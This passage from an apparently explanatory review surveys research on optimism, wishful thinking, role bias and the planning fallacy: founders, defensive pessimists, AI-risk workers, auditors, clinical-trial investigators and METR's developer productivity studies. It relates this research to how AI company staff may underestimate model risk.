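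The hopeful group enjoyed the maths test about as much as the other group, rating their enjoyment at 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.51.

### Company founders

Founders take on years of uncertain work with their own money, and they are very optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. On average, they put their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third put their own odds at 10 out of 10. Earlier studies suggested that, at best, fewer than half of businesses lasted more than five years under the same owner. Nine factors related to how well prepared the owners were, including education, experience and starting capital, explained only about 1% of the variation in their optimism.

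At least half of these owners were working 60 hours a week or more. Cooper and colleagues think optimism may have helped keep them going, but they mainly suspect that people talk up a choice once they have made it. If so, optimism is a result of commitment and may not be a condition for it. The survey is not enough to settle this, because it included hardly any pessimists for comparison. It also reached owners after a median of 12 months in business, which left out those who had already given up.

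Optimism does not clearly help the business. Hmieleski and Baron (2009), in *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, found that companies with more optimistic founders grew less in revenue and employment. The pattern was stronger among founders who had started companies before and in fast-changing industries, and AI is one of the fastest-changing. According to *Optimism*, a blog post about the paper, the study covered 207 founders whose firms averaged 5.7 years old. Most of these firms had therefore already survived for some time, so the study does not show whether optimism helped them survive.

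Optimists may do worse because they learn less from bad news. *Failing to Learn from Failure*, which draws on company data and a laboratory experiment with 205 entrepreneurs, reports that the more optimistic were less likely to revise their expectations after negative feedback, and revised them by less. But the same stubbornness can keep founders trying after a setback, as the morale argument holds. *Optimistic entrepreneurs and new product introductions in high technology industries* (2018) covers 333 new American companies and reports that those with optimistic founders that had fallen short of their goals introduced new products at the highest rate. Product launches are evidence of effort, though, and the new products may not have sold.

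Other findings are more favourable to confident people. *The relationship of self-efficacy with entrepreneurial success* pools 159 samples and reports a correlation of 0.24 between success and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do what a task requires. That is about 6% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.44 between confidence in specifically entrepreneurial skills and measures of success that were at least partly financial. Some of this correlation must arise because success builds confidence, since people who are good at running companies have reason to believe they are.

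Kraft, Guenther and colleagues acknowledge in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (2022) that studies of overconfidence disagree. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), an analysis of 199 studies, challenges the usual view that chief executives' overconfidence harms performance. *Thanks, but No Thanks* reports that highly optimistic founders were rewarded, although optimism led founders to take less outside funding. Hmieleski and Baron's result may therefore not hold for every kind of company or measure of optimism.

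Founders are also an imperfect comparison for AI staff. A shopkeeper's main risk is that the shop will fail, so an optimistic forecast of success is also a low estimate of risk. An AI model can succeed commercially and still be dangerous.

### Preparing by imagining failure

Some people work best when they expect things to go badly. Norem and Cantor (1986), in *Defensive pessimism*, studied people who cope with anxiety by setting low expectations before a risky task. These people performed worse when the experimenters interfered with this strategy.

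Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, explains how defensive pessimism works. An anxious traveller imagines heavy traffic on the way to the airport, a lost suitcase and a cancelled hotel booking, so she leaves early, packs a spare suit and a second copy of her presentation, and calls the hotel. Each imagined problem suggests a specific precaution, and taking it helps her control her anxiety. Norem distinguishes this from rumination, in which people go over past failures without reaching a plan.

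Several experiments suggest that hope hinders defensive pessimists, who set low expectations and think through what might happen before a task. They scored lower and felt more anxious when researchers distracted them beforehand than when they thought through the possible outcomes. In two other studies, they did worse after researchers improved their mood. They also reported more progress on personal goals over several weeks when researchers prompted them to think through what they were doing. On most objective measures they do as well as people who set high expectations and avoid thinking about what might happen, though they report more stress.

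People who normally avoid imagining outcomes do worse when they have to, so making every employee rehearse disasters could harm some people's work. But cheering up an anxious safety engineer could also make her worse at her job, because imagining failures prompts her to prepare.

Defensive pessimists work without expecting to succeed and, since they dwell on what could go wrong, without believing that the danger is small. They may also enjoy the work less, since they often report more negative feelings. But they still believe that their effort matters, or they would have no reason to prepare. Their forecasts can be wrong, since they expect to do badly even when they have done as well as optimists in the past. In an AI company, this habit could push risk estimates up. The studies of defensive pessimists are weaker evidence about work that is likely to fail, because the people in them mostly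 succeeded, and regular success may help them keep going.

### Working against poor odds

People who think AI will probably end in catastrophe, and who work to prevent it, are a harder test. In theory, high stakes can make up for low odds. In the earlier model, where confidence is a source of effort, a researcher who undervalued future rewards would start a task with a reward of 100 only if her chance of success was above 50%. With a reward of 1,000 and the same effort, a chance just above 5% would be enough.

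Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, saw that this might not be enough in practice. In *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* (2022), he wrote that people find it hard to care about doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero. He suggested they work for "dignity" instead, measured by humanity's log-odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds. The proposal lets people believe their effort matters without expecting to succeed.

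Yudkowsky also objected to the reasoning that the morale argument describes, in which people believe in a doubtful plan because everyone is dead anyway if it fails. He thought this only helped them escape an unpleasant thought. The error compounds with each optimistic assumption. If a team assumes three independent pieces of luck, each with a 30% chance, it is planning for a world that has less than a 3% chance of existing.

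Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied in *Don't Die with Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs* (2022). He thought talk of dying with dignity would discourage people, and preferred a rule from card games, that a losing player should work out which cards could still win the game and play as if she will draw one. This keeps attention on winning without requiring anyone to believe it is likely. But a player who acts for hours as though the right card is coming may start to expect it, so the rule is safe only if she remembers the real odds.

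Others have argued that dread does damage. In *Here's the Exit* (2022), a writer known as Valentine suggested that many people absorbed in AI doom are acting out stress from elsewhere in their lives, and that this stress distorts their thinking. If he is right, pessimists may also be reaching their conclusion because it meets an emotional need. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, takes a middle position. In *Detach the Grim-o-Meter* (2015), he advised people not to tie their mood to the state of the world, so that someone can think the situation is terrible and still enjoy her day.

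These writers show that some people can work for years while expecting to fail, so not everyone needs to expect success. They do not show how common this is, since people who lost heart and left are less likely to write essays about motivation. Most of them were also trying to prevent a disaster, so a high estimate of danger gave them a reason to work, whereas it could give an engineer who builds the models a reason to stop.

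In 2024 MIRI announced that it was shifting its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its staff did not need optimism to keep working on AI risk, but pessimism about technical research changed the organization's main work. An AI company depends on its staff to keep building models, so a similar loss of confidence could harm it much more.

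## Experiments on whether people underestimate dangers they want to be small

An AI company needs its staff to keep building, so the staff have a reason to want the danger to be small. It is hard to tell whether that wish lowers their risk estimates, because nobody knows the true risk and people choose their own jobs. Experiments can avoid both problems, since researchers can know the right answer and randomly assign who has a reason to want the danger to be small. Several teams have run such experiments, though with much smaller dangers than those of advanced AI.

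### Judging a threat while dreading it

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran the most direct test. They showed 60 people in Amsterdam a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and asked whether the stripes leaned left or right. When the stripes leaned in the dangerous direction, a painful electric shock followed within eight seconds one time in three. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and they could earn money by being accurate, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. If they wanted to believe they were safe, they would be more accurate on safe patches than on dangerous ones.

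The researchers found this gap, and found it again online when they threatened participants with losing money instead of with shocks. They kept switching which pattern was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" cannot explain the gap.

| Threat | Task | Participants | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge one striped patch | 60 | 4 points |
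| Losing money | Judge one striped patch | 221 | 17 points |
| Losing money | Judge a series of eight patches | 426 | 4 points |
| Losing money | Say whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | 8 points |
| Losing money (later study) | Judge one striped patch | 300 | 14 points |
| Missing out on a gain (later study) | Judge one striped patch | 300 | −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. At those rates, if half the patterns had been dangerous, participants would have reported danger about 46% of the time instead of 50%. In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. When the danger was a shock, the bias reached about 8 points for the hardest patterns and was not statistically significant for the easier ones.

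When there was no threat, participants' accuracy was between their scores for safe and dangerous patterns. This suggests that the threat pushed their answers in one direction rather than simply making them careless. The 81% who understood that answering "safe" would not protect them were about as biased as the rest, so the bias probably did not come from a mistaken belief that it would.

Participants differed a good deal in their bias, and some leaned towards seeing danger. A participant's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with her bias in the other half, so it was a fairly stable trait. Those who described themselves as defensive pessimists tended to show less of the bias.

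These experiments support the idea that people underestimate dangers they dread. They support the morale argument less strongly, because dread alone lowered the estimates of participants who had no project to believe in and no team to keep going. If dread of a catastrophe lowers estimates in the same way, it should lower outsiders' estimates too, and insiders' estimates would not be unusually low.

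### Paying people to be accurate

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people should be less biased when errors do them more harm. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer up to 200-fold, from 5p to £10. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments their bias did not shrink. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made them more anxious but not significantly more biased. The researchers suggest that people deceive themselves as much as they can given the evidence, without weighing the harms and benefits.

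The dot task was different because participants could get better evidence by trying harder. They had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots, long enough to count them. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias, while the 53% who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced the bias, but only by getting them to look more carefully.

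This suggests that rewards and penalties for accuracy would help AI companies most with questions staff can settle by further testing, such as whether a model can complete a certain task. They would help less with questions like whether a future model will pursue hidden goals, where extra effort may not make the evidence much clearer.

### Once the decision is made

A more specific form of the morale argument says that commitment to a project changes how people see danger. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, defended the view that mildly flattering beliefs about oneself and the future are good for mental health. That left open how people with such beliefs would notice bad news. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, proposed that people are fairly realistic while they choose a goal and become more optimistic once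 they start to carry it out.

They randomly gave students one of two exercises. Some weighed the pros and cons of an unresolved personal decision, such as whether to go to graduate school. Others took a project they had already decided on and planned when, where and how they would carry out its five main steps. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely various misfortunes were to happen to them and to the average student. The scores below add up how much safer students thought they were than the average student, so zero means they thought they were equally at risk.

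| Misfortunes | After weighing a decision | No exercise | After planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, including a car accident and depression (first study) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| Four that people see as controllable, such as divorce (second study) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Four that people see as uncontrollable, such as diabetes (second study) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Planning a project made students feel safer, while weighing a decision had little effect. The projects were unrelated to the risks. For example, students who had just planned how to find a good job felt less likely to be mugged. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the second link in the morale argument, in which optimism about the work spreads to unrelated dangers. Planners were also in a better mood than students who weighed a decision, but this did not explain the difference in perceived risk.

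In a third study, 80 male students in Munich reflected on an unresolved decision or on a project they had already chosen. Those who were still deciding reported an average of 1.7 thoughts about good consequences and 1.9 about bad ones. Those who had decided but not yet started reported 1.2 and 0.2, even though Taylor and Gollwitzer had asked them to consider whether they had made the right choice. Staff who write a risk report about a model they are already building are in a similar position to the students who had decided.

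The comparison with the students who did no exercise is loose, because the researchers had not assigned them at random and they filled in the questionnaire together in a classroom. Nobody checked what later happened to the students, so we can't tell whether the planners were too optimistic or the others too gloomy. The researchers also took the measurements within minutes of the exercise, so we can learn little from them about people who have been carrying out a plan for years.

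Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets affect risk perception and risk-taking behavior*, again found that planners judged their own risks more optimistically than people who were weighing a decision. Whether planners also take more risks is less certain. Keller (2018) reported that they were more willing to take risks in a balloon-inflating game, but not in a card game that also measures risk-taking.

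### Taking a side

Staff at an AI company have a side, as lawyers and their clients do. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both read the same case file, predicted what a judge would award, and tried to settle. In one experiment with 94 pairs, some pairs learned their sides before reading the file and others afterwards. The plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 when they knew their sides first and by about $7,000 when they did not. Pairs who knew their sides first failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others.

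Both groups had the same interests by the time they made their predictions. They differed only in whether they already had a side when they read the evidence, which suggests that much of the bias arises during reading. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively, and that correcting for this can lead to more settlements. Staff at an AI company always know their side before they see a model's test results, so asking them to be fair when they write the summary may be too late.

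Professionals are susceptible too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult hypothetical cases. Auditors told that the company under review had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time. Those told they were working for an outside investor approved the same accounts 21% of the time. Nobody paid them to please the imaginary client, and neither age nor years of experience made a difference. The effect was modest, though, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items showed only a weak trend in the same direction.

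Moore and colleagues then tested whether people believe their own slanted judgments. In groups of four, ordinary volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After giving their advice, the advisers wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it was close to the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Advisers to sellers put the value at $17.6 million on average and advisers to buyers at $9.8 million. Advisers paid a fixed fee were about as biased as those whose fee depended on the client's success.

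The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Those who worked for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a further experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the estimates were. An employee who sincerely says she has allowed for her bias may have allowed for very little of it.

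Outside the laboratory the effect is smaller. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. After preparing, debaters put the chance that a factual claim was true about 7 points higher if it helped their side than if it helped the other side. They also thought their side was about 6 points more likely to win debates in other rooms. These gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average effect across the study's three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Those earlier figures may be inflated, since other researchers who repeated the lawsuit experiment in 2019 found effects about half as large as the original ones.

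Neither hearing the opposing arguments for an hour nor raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 removed the bias. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. AI researchers might similarly be careful about each test result and still lean towards their own side when they judge the results as a whole.

Real lawyers have more at stake. *Let's Not Make a Deal*, by Kiser, Asher and McShane, examined 2,054 cases in which one or both sides refused a settlement and went on to arbitration or trial. In 61% of cases, plaintiffs did no better than the offer they had refused, and in 24%, defendants did no better. But cases are more likely to reach arbitration or trial when one side is too hopeful, so these figures overstate how often lawyers misjudge their cases in general.

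### Whether the optimism is real

There are good reasons to doubt that people generally tend to believe what they want to be true. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and, according to Engelmann and colleagues' summary, found that people's predictions leaned towards the outcome they wanted but their stated probabilities and confidence did not. For example, someone guessing a coin toss may choose the side that pays while knowing that the chance is 50%.

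If this is right, a company's yes-or-no decisions about whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold could be more vulnerable to wishful thinking than its stated probabilities. The shock experiment is some evidence against such a sharp difference. Its participants also stated how confident they were, and these answers were about as biased as their choices. Even so, their average stated belief that they had seen a dangerous patch was 48.6%, when the truth was 50%.

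Experiments on hoped-for gains have also had mixed results. One researcher found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another found no difference in how people responded to good and bad news about winning prizes. In Engelmann and colleagues' comparison, participants who stood to gain money leaned slightly towards pessimism, which may explain these results. Based on that evidence, a valuable shareholding might distort an employee's judgment less than the fear of losing it.

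In 2011, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn made a more basic objection to surveys in which people compare their own risk with the average person's. Taylor and Gollwitzer noted that at least 120 studies had found that most people think they are safer than their peers. Harris and Hahn argued that unbiased people could produce this result. Suppose 10 of 100 people will get an illness and each person knows whether she is one of them. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), 90 people truthfully answer −3 and 10 answer +3. The average is −2.4, which looks like extreme optimism even though everyone is right. Real people know less about their future, but a similar distortion can arise whenever a few people bear most of the risk.

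A small sample can add to this effect if it happens to include none of the few people at high risk. So can people's tendency to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are. If an illness strikes 2% of people, a woman who puts the average risk at 10% and her own at 6% seems optimistic because she rates her risk below average, even though she has overestimated it threefold.

This objection applies to AI companies. Andrew Critch predicted that developers would think their own systems safer than their rivals'. A survey of ten companies could find this, and nine of the ten would be right if one reckless company accounted for most of the danger.

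James Shepperd, Neil Weinstein and two colleagues replied in 2013 that the criticism mainly affects studies that compare a group's average rating with that of its average peer. It applies less to studies that compare each person's forecast with what happens to that person, and little to experiments with random assignment. The artefact could explain why all of Taylor and Gollwitzer's students thought themselves safer than average, but it would affect planners and deciders alike, so it does not explain the difference between them. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and did not ask participants to compare themselves with other people.

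Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people revise their estimates of how likely a misfortune is more after good news than after bad. Critics replied that ordinary statistical reasoning could produce the same pattern, and in 2022 a team that included Harris and Hahn found the pattern for neutral events, where the news was neither good nor bad. So if a company's risk estimate falls quickly after reassuring tests and rises slowly after alarming ones, that alone would not prove that its staff are in denial.

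### From small gambles to rare catastrophes

None of these researchers asked experts to estimate the chance of a rare, unprecedented event. Most of the experiments concern events with a chance near 50%, where a shift of a few points makes little difference. We can extend the results to rarer dangers if we assume that the bias lowers the odds by the same proportion. The bias in stated beliefs in the shock experiment would then turn a true risk of 10% into an estimate of 9.5%, and the bias in choices in the most biased experiment would turn it into 7.4%. Both errors are smaller than the one in the earlier hiring example, where 10% became 4.8%. Nobody has tested the same-proportion assumption.

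Small errors can build up when an estimate has several parts. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen, each with a chance of 50%, so that the true risk is 6.25%. If staff put each chance at 46%, in line with the average shift that Engelmann and colleagues found, they would estimate the risk at about 4.5%, more than a quarter too low. A reviewer who looked at any one of the four figures would probably not object.

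The findings on ambiguity apply best to AI labs, because evidence about catastrophic AI risk is extremely ambiguous. The finding that accuracy bonuses fail to reduce the bias when people cannot get clearer evidence applies equally well. The dread in the experiments is less comparable, because participants waited seconds for a shock they could not prevent, while AI staff work for years on a danger they can help reduce. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether a chance to act would weaken the bias.

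The experiments on roles also suggest that errors can go in both directions. Auditors who thought they worked for an investor were stricter than those who thought they worked for the company. By the same logic, safety researchers whose job is to find problems should tend to give higher risk estimates than engineers who need the model to ship, and a company's overall estimate would depend on whose judgment counts for more. However, employees chose their roles, so a gap between the two teams could also come from differences in who chose each role.

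An AI company could separate these explanations with a version of the auditors' experiment. It would give a few dozen staff the same test results for an unfamiliar model, tell a random half that they will next prepare its release and the other half that they will look for reasons to delay it, and ask everyone for a private estimate of the danger. Random assignment would remove the effect of who chose which job, so a gap between the two groups would show how much a role alone can change an expert's estimate.

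## Forecasts people make about their own work

People planning their own projects know things that participants in laboratory studies do not, such as how they intend to do the work and how their earlier projects went. Researchers can also score their forecasts, because the outcomes are known within weeks or years. Most of these forecasts are about time and success rather than danger, but they show how well people judge work they have already committed to.

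### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They attributed it to the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own project.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of students that tested this idea. In the first, 37 psychology students close to finishing their honours theses predicted when they would hand them in. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

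| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

The students took 64% longer on average than their best estimates, and half missed even their worst-case dates. The average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The worst-case result is the most worrying for a risk report, because a pessimistic estimate is supposed to provide a margin of safety.

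Even so, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A safety team could similarly rank its models correctly by danger and still underestimate how dangerous each one is.

In the second study, 104 students each described a school project, such as an essay, and a personal task, such as repairing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They were 74% sure of finishing the school projects on time but finished only 37% of them by then. For the personal tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. The half of the students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, which makes it less likely that students gave early dates to look good.

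Students in the third study thought aloud while making their forecasts. About 71% of their remarks were about their plans, 7% about past projects, and only 3% about things that might go wrong. Buehler and colleagues then asked them to explain a time they had finished late and a time a friend had. The students gave more temporary and specific causes for their own lateness than for their friend's. The paper's example is an academic who blames a visit from her in-laws for an unfinished pile of weekend work, and so expects to finish everything on the next weekend without visitors. A safety team could do the same by finding a separate one-off cause for each in a series of broken safeguards.

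Most of this can be explained without morale. A student with no preference for one forecast over another would make the same mistake if she thought only about her plan. Buehler and colleagues leave some room for motives. They suspect that people are quickest to dismiss their own history when they dislike its implications, and note that optimism may have pleased and motivated the students and done them little harm, as long as they met their deadlines. This second idea is close to Brunnermeier and Parker's account of comforting beliefs.

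Some of the lateness may also come from procrastination. Brunnermeier (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, describes a second part of the phenomenon, in which people spread their effort poorly and tend to do most of the work at the end. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, students' finishing dates correlated strongly with their deadlines (0.82), but their forecasts did so only weakly (0.23). Those students may have known how much work the essay needed but misjudged when they would start.

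### Forecasts by observers

The morale argument implies that outsiders should be less optimistic than the people doing the work. Buehler and colleagues checked this in their fifth study by asking 123 students to forecast when particular students in another study would finish a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Each observer knew the other student's deadline and forecast, and had read that student's thoughts about the task, their record with similar assignments, or both.

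On average, the students doing the tutorial predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days, and the observers predicted 8.5. The students actually took an average of 6.8 days. About 48% of observers mentioned the other student's record, while 2% of the students doing the task mentioned their own. Observers were also about four times as likely as those students to mention possible problems.

The observers were too pessimistic, and their forecasts were no more accurate than those of the students doing the task. The observers missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. If outside reviewers of an AI company give a higher risk estimate than its staff, the gap alone does not show which estimate is more accurate.

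### Taking the outside view

To take the outside view, a forecaster collects similar past cases and starts from their typical result. She departs from it only if she has good reason to think her case is different. For example, a researcher might find that her last six projects took 1.5 times as long as she had planned. If she plans eight months for the seventh, she should forecast twelve. Planners of public works use a formal version of this method called reference class forecasting.

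Buehler and colleagues tested a simple form of it in their fourth study, using the same computer tutorial. They randomly divided 123 students into three groups.

| What students did before forecasting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled when they had finished similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
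| Recalled this, and described how the tutorial could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past did little by itself to make students' predictions less optimistic. Students who had just reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline still predicted that they would finish this assignment much earlier. The optimism disappeared only when they had to connect their record to the current assignment.

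However, the students' individual forecasts were no more accurate. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of the students who were still too optimistic. That would be good enough for a company that wants its forecasts to be right on average, but not for one deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

Past performance can also be misleading. The students finished the tutorial well ahead of their usual pace, so any who had relied only on their records would have been much too pessimistic.

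Imagining what could go wrong does not seem to substitute for a record of past results. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, had people describe how a task might go badly before they forecast when they would finish it. This did not change their forecasts, and they rated the bad scenarios as less plausible than the good ones. Asking engineers at an AI company to write a disaster scenario may likewise leave their risk estimates unchanged.

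### Discussion and rewards for speed

Teams can be more optimistic than their members. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, studied group projects ranging from short laboratory tasks to large real ones. Both individuals and groups underestimated how long the work would take, and forecasts made through group discussion were more optimistic. Discussion drew people's attention to factors that would help them succeed, which, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society, included their own skill and the apparent ability of their team-mates. According to the same summary, the researchers advised organizations to collect separate forecasts and combine them. An AI company could follow this advice by asking staff for their risk estimates before they meet to discuss them.

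Professionals do not always follow the students' pattern. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, had software experts with different backgrounds estimate the effort a project would need, and present group discussion as a way to reduce their over-optimism. Discussion could plausibly help such a group because one member may know about work the others have forgotten, whereas students who share a task mostly overlook the same things. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* found little research on remedies. It notes that planning poker, in which programmers choose their estimates privately and reveal them together, stops people from copying the first number they hear but does not address optimism.

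Rewards for speed seem to make people more optimistic about when they will finish. Buehler, Griffin and Tara MacDonald reported in 1997 that people who stood to gain money by finishing early predicted earlier finishes. Messervey found a similar pattern in *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (2002), a master's thesis that Buehler supervised. Without a reward, groups in a laboratory overestimated how long they would need to solve a puzzle. When Messervey offered new groups money for finishing quickly, they underestimated the time, and discussion made them more optimistic still. She also told the new groups how long earlier puzzles had taken, so the money may not explain the whole change. But the 1997 result is the best evidence among these experiments that wanting an outcome changes a forecast, and AI companies have strong reasons to want their models finished early.

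### Scientists judging their own clinical trials

Medical researchers resemble AI staff more than students do, because they are experts who have spent years on uncertain projects. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each estimated the chances that their own trial would find a statistically significant benefit, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close on time. The research team later compared these forecasts with the results and with the usual rates for trials in general.

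| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 27.3% |

Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators in charge of the trials scored 0.25 on benefit, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on closing on time. Someone who knew nothing about the trials and gave the usual rate for each outcome would have done better on both recruitment (0.26) and closing on time (0.14).

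The investigators were much better at predicting whether their trials would find a benefit. When one trial found a benefit and another did not, they had rated the first as more likely to do so about three-quarters of the time. They also overestimated the chance of a benefit by only 16 percentage points, compared with 36 for recruitment and 59 for closing on time. Recruitment and timing depend partly on the investigator's own efforts, whereas whether a drug works is a fact about the world, like whether a model is dangerous. If that difference explains the pattern, labs' estimates of danger may be less biased than their schedules.

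The survey also asked investigators for the probability that severe side effects would exceed a set level. This is the forecast most like an AI company's risk estimate, but nobody scored it. Benjamin and colleagues left out the results because trials report side effects too inconsistently.

Only one in six of the investigators replied, and they were not paid for accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues add that some may have had private doubts but felt that they should sound confident. If so, part of the gap would be strategic misrepresentation, or at least politeness.

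Their paper also describes a result that counts against morale as the cause. In a study of neurologists, *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues found that researchers working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. The comparison is weak because the study covered only three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Still, if a whole field is too hopeful about new treatments, outside experts from the same field will not correct the people running the trials.

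### Developers judging how much AI helps them

METR ran a similar test on a question closer to AI companies' own work, which is how much AI speeds up programming. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers predicted the effect of AI beforehand and estimated it again afterwards, and outside experts made predictions too. The results are easiest to compare for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

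| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 62 |
| Developers, in advance | 76 |
| Developers, afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but after doing the work they still thought it had made them faster. They kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Since they were free to ignore the tools, their optimism may have slowed them down. They had a good sense of the tasks themselves, and their forecasts of how long each would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

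This looks like ordinary error rather than an effect of morale. The outside experts, who had no part in the work, were further from the truth than the developers, so the expectation of a large gain did not depend on belonging to the team.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from these results. The projects were mature and complex, and the developers knew them so well that AI could help them less. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

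### What the 2026 data changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

The true gain was probably larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI tended to opt out or hold back the tasks it helped with most. Some refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up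 materially and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

The developers' forecasts also had some predictive value this time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain.

A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved her a fifth of her time was probably wrong at the start of the year and may have been right by the end. When a technology improves this fast, an optimistic belief can become true before research showing it was false is finished. The outside view can also become inaccurate, because it relies on past cases that may no longer apply.

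METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, on questions about the value of their work, which account for people using AI on extra tasks of little importance. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine the resulting work in two of these cases and concluded that both people had overstated their gains.

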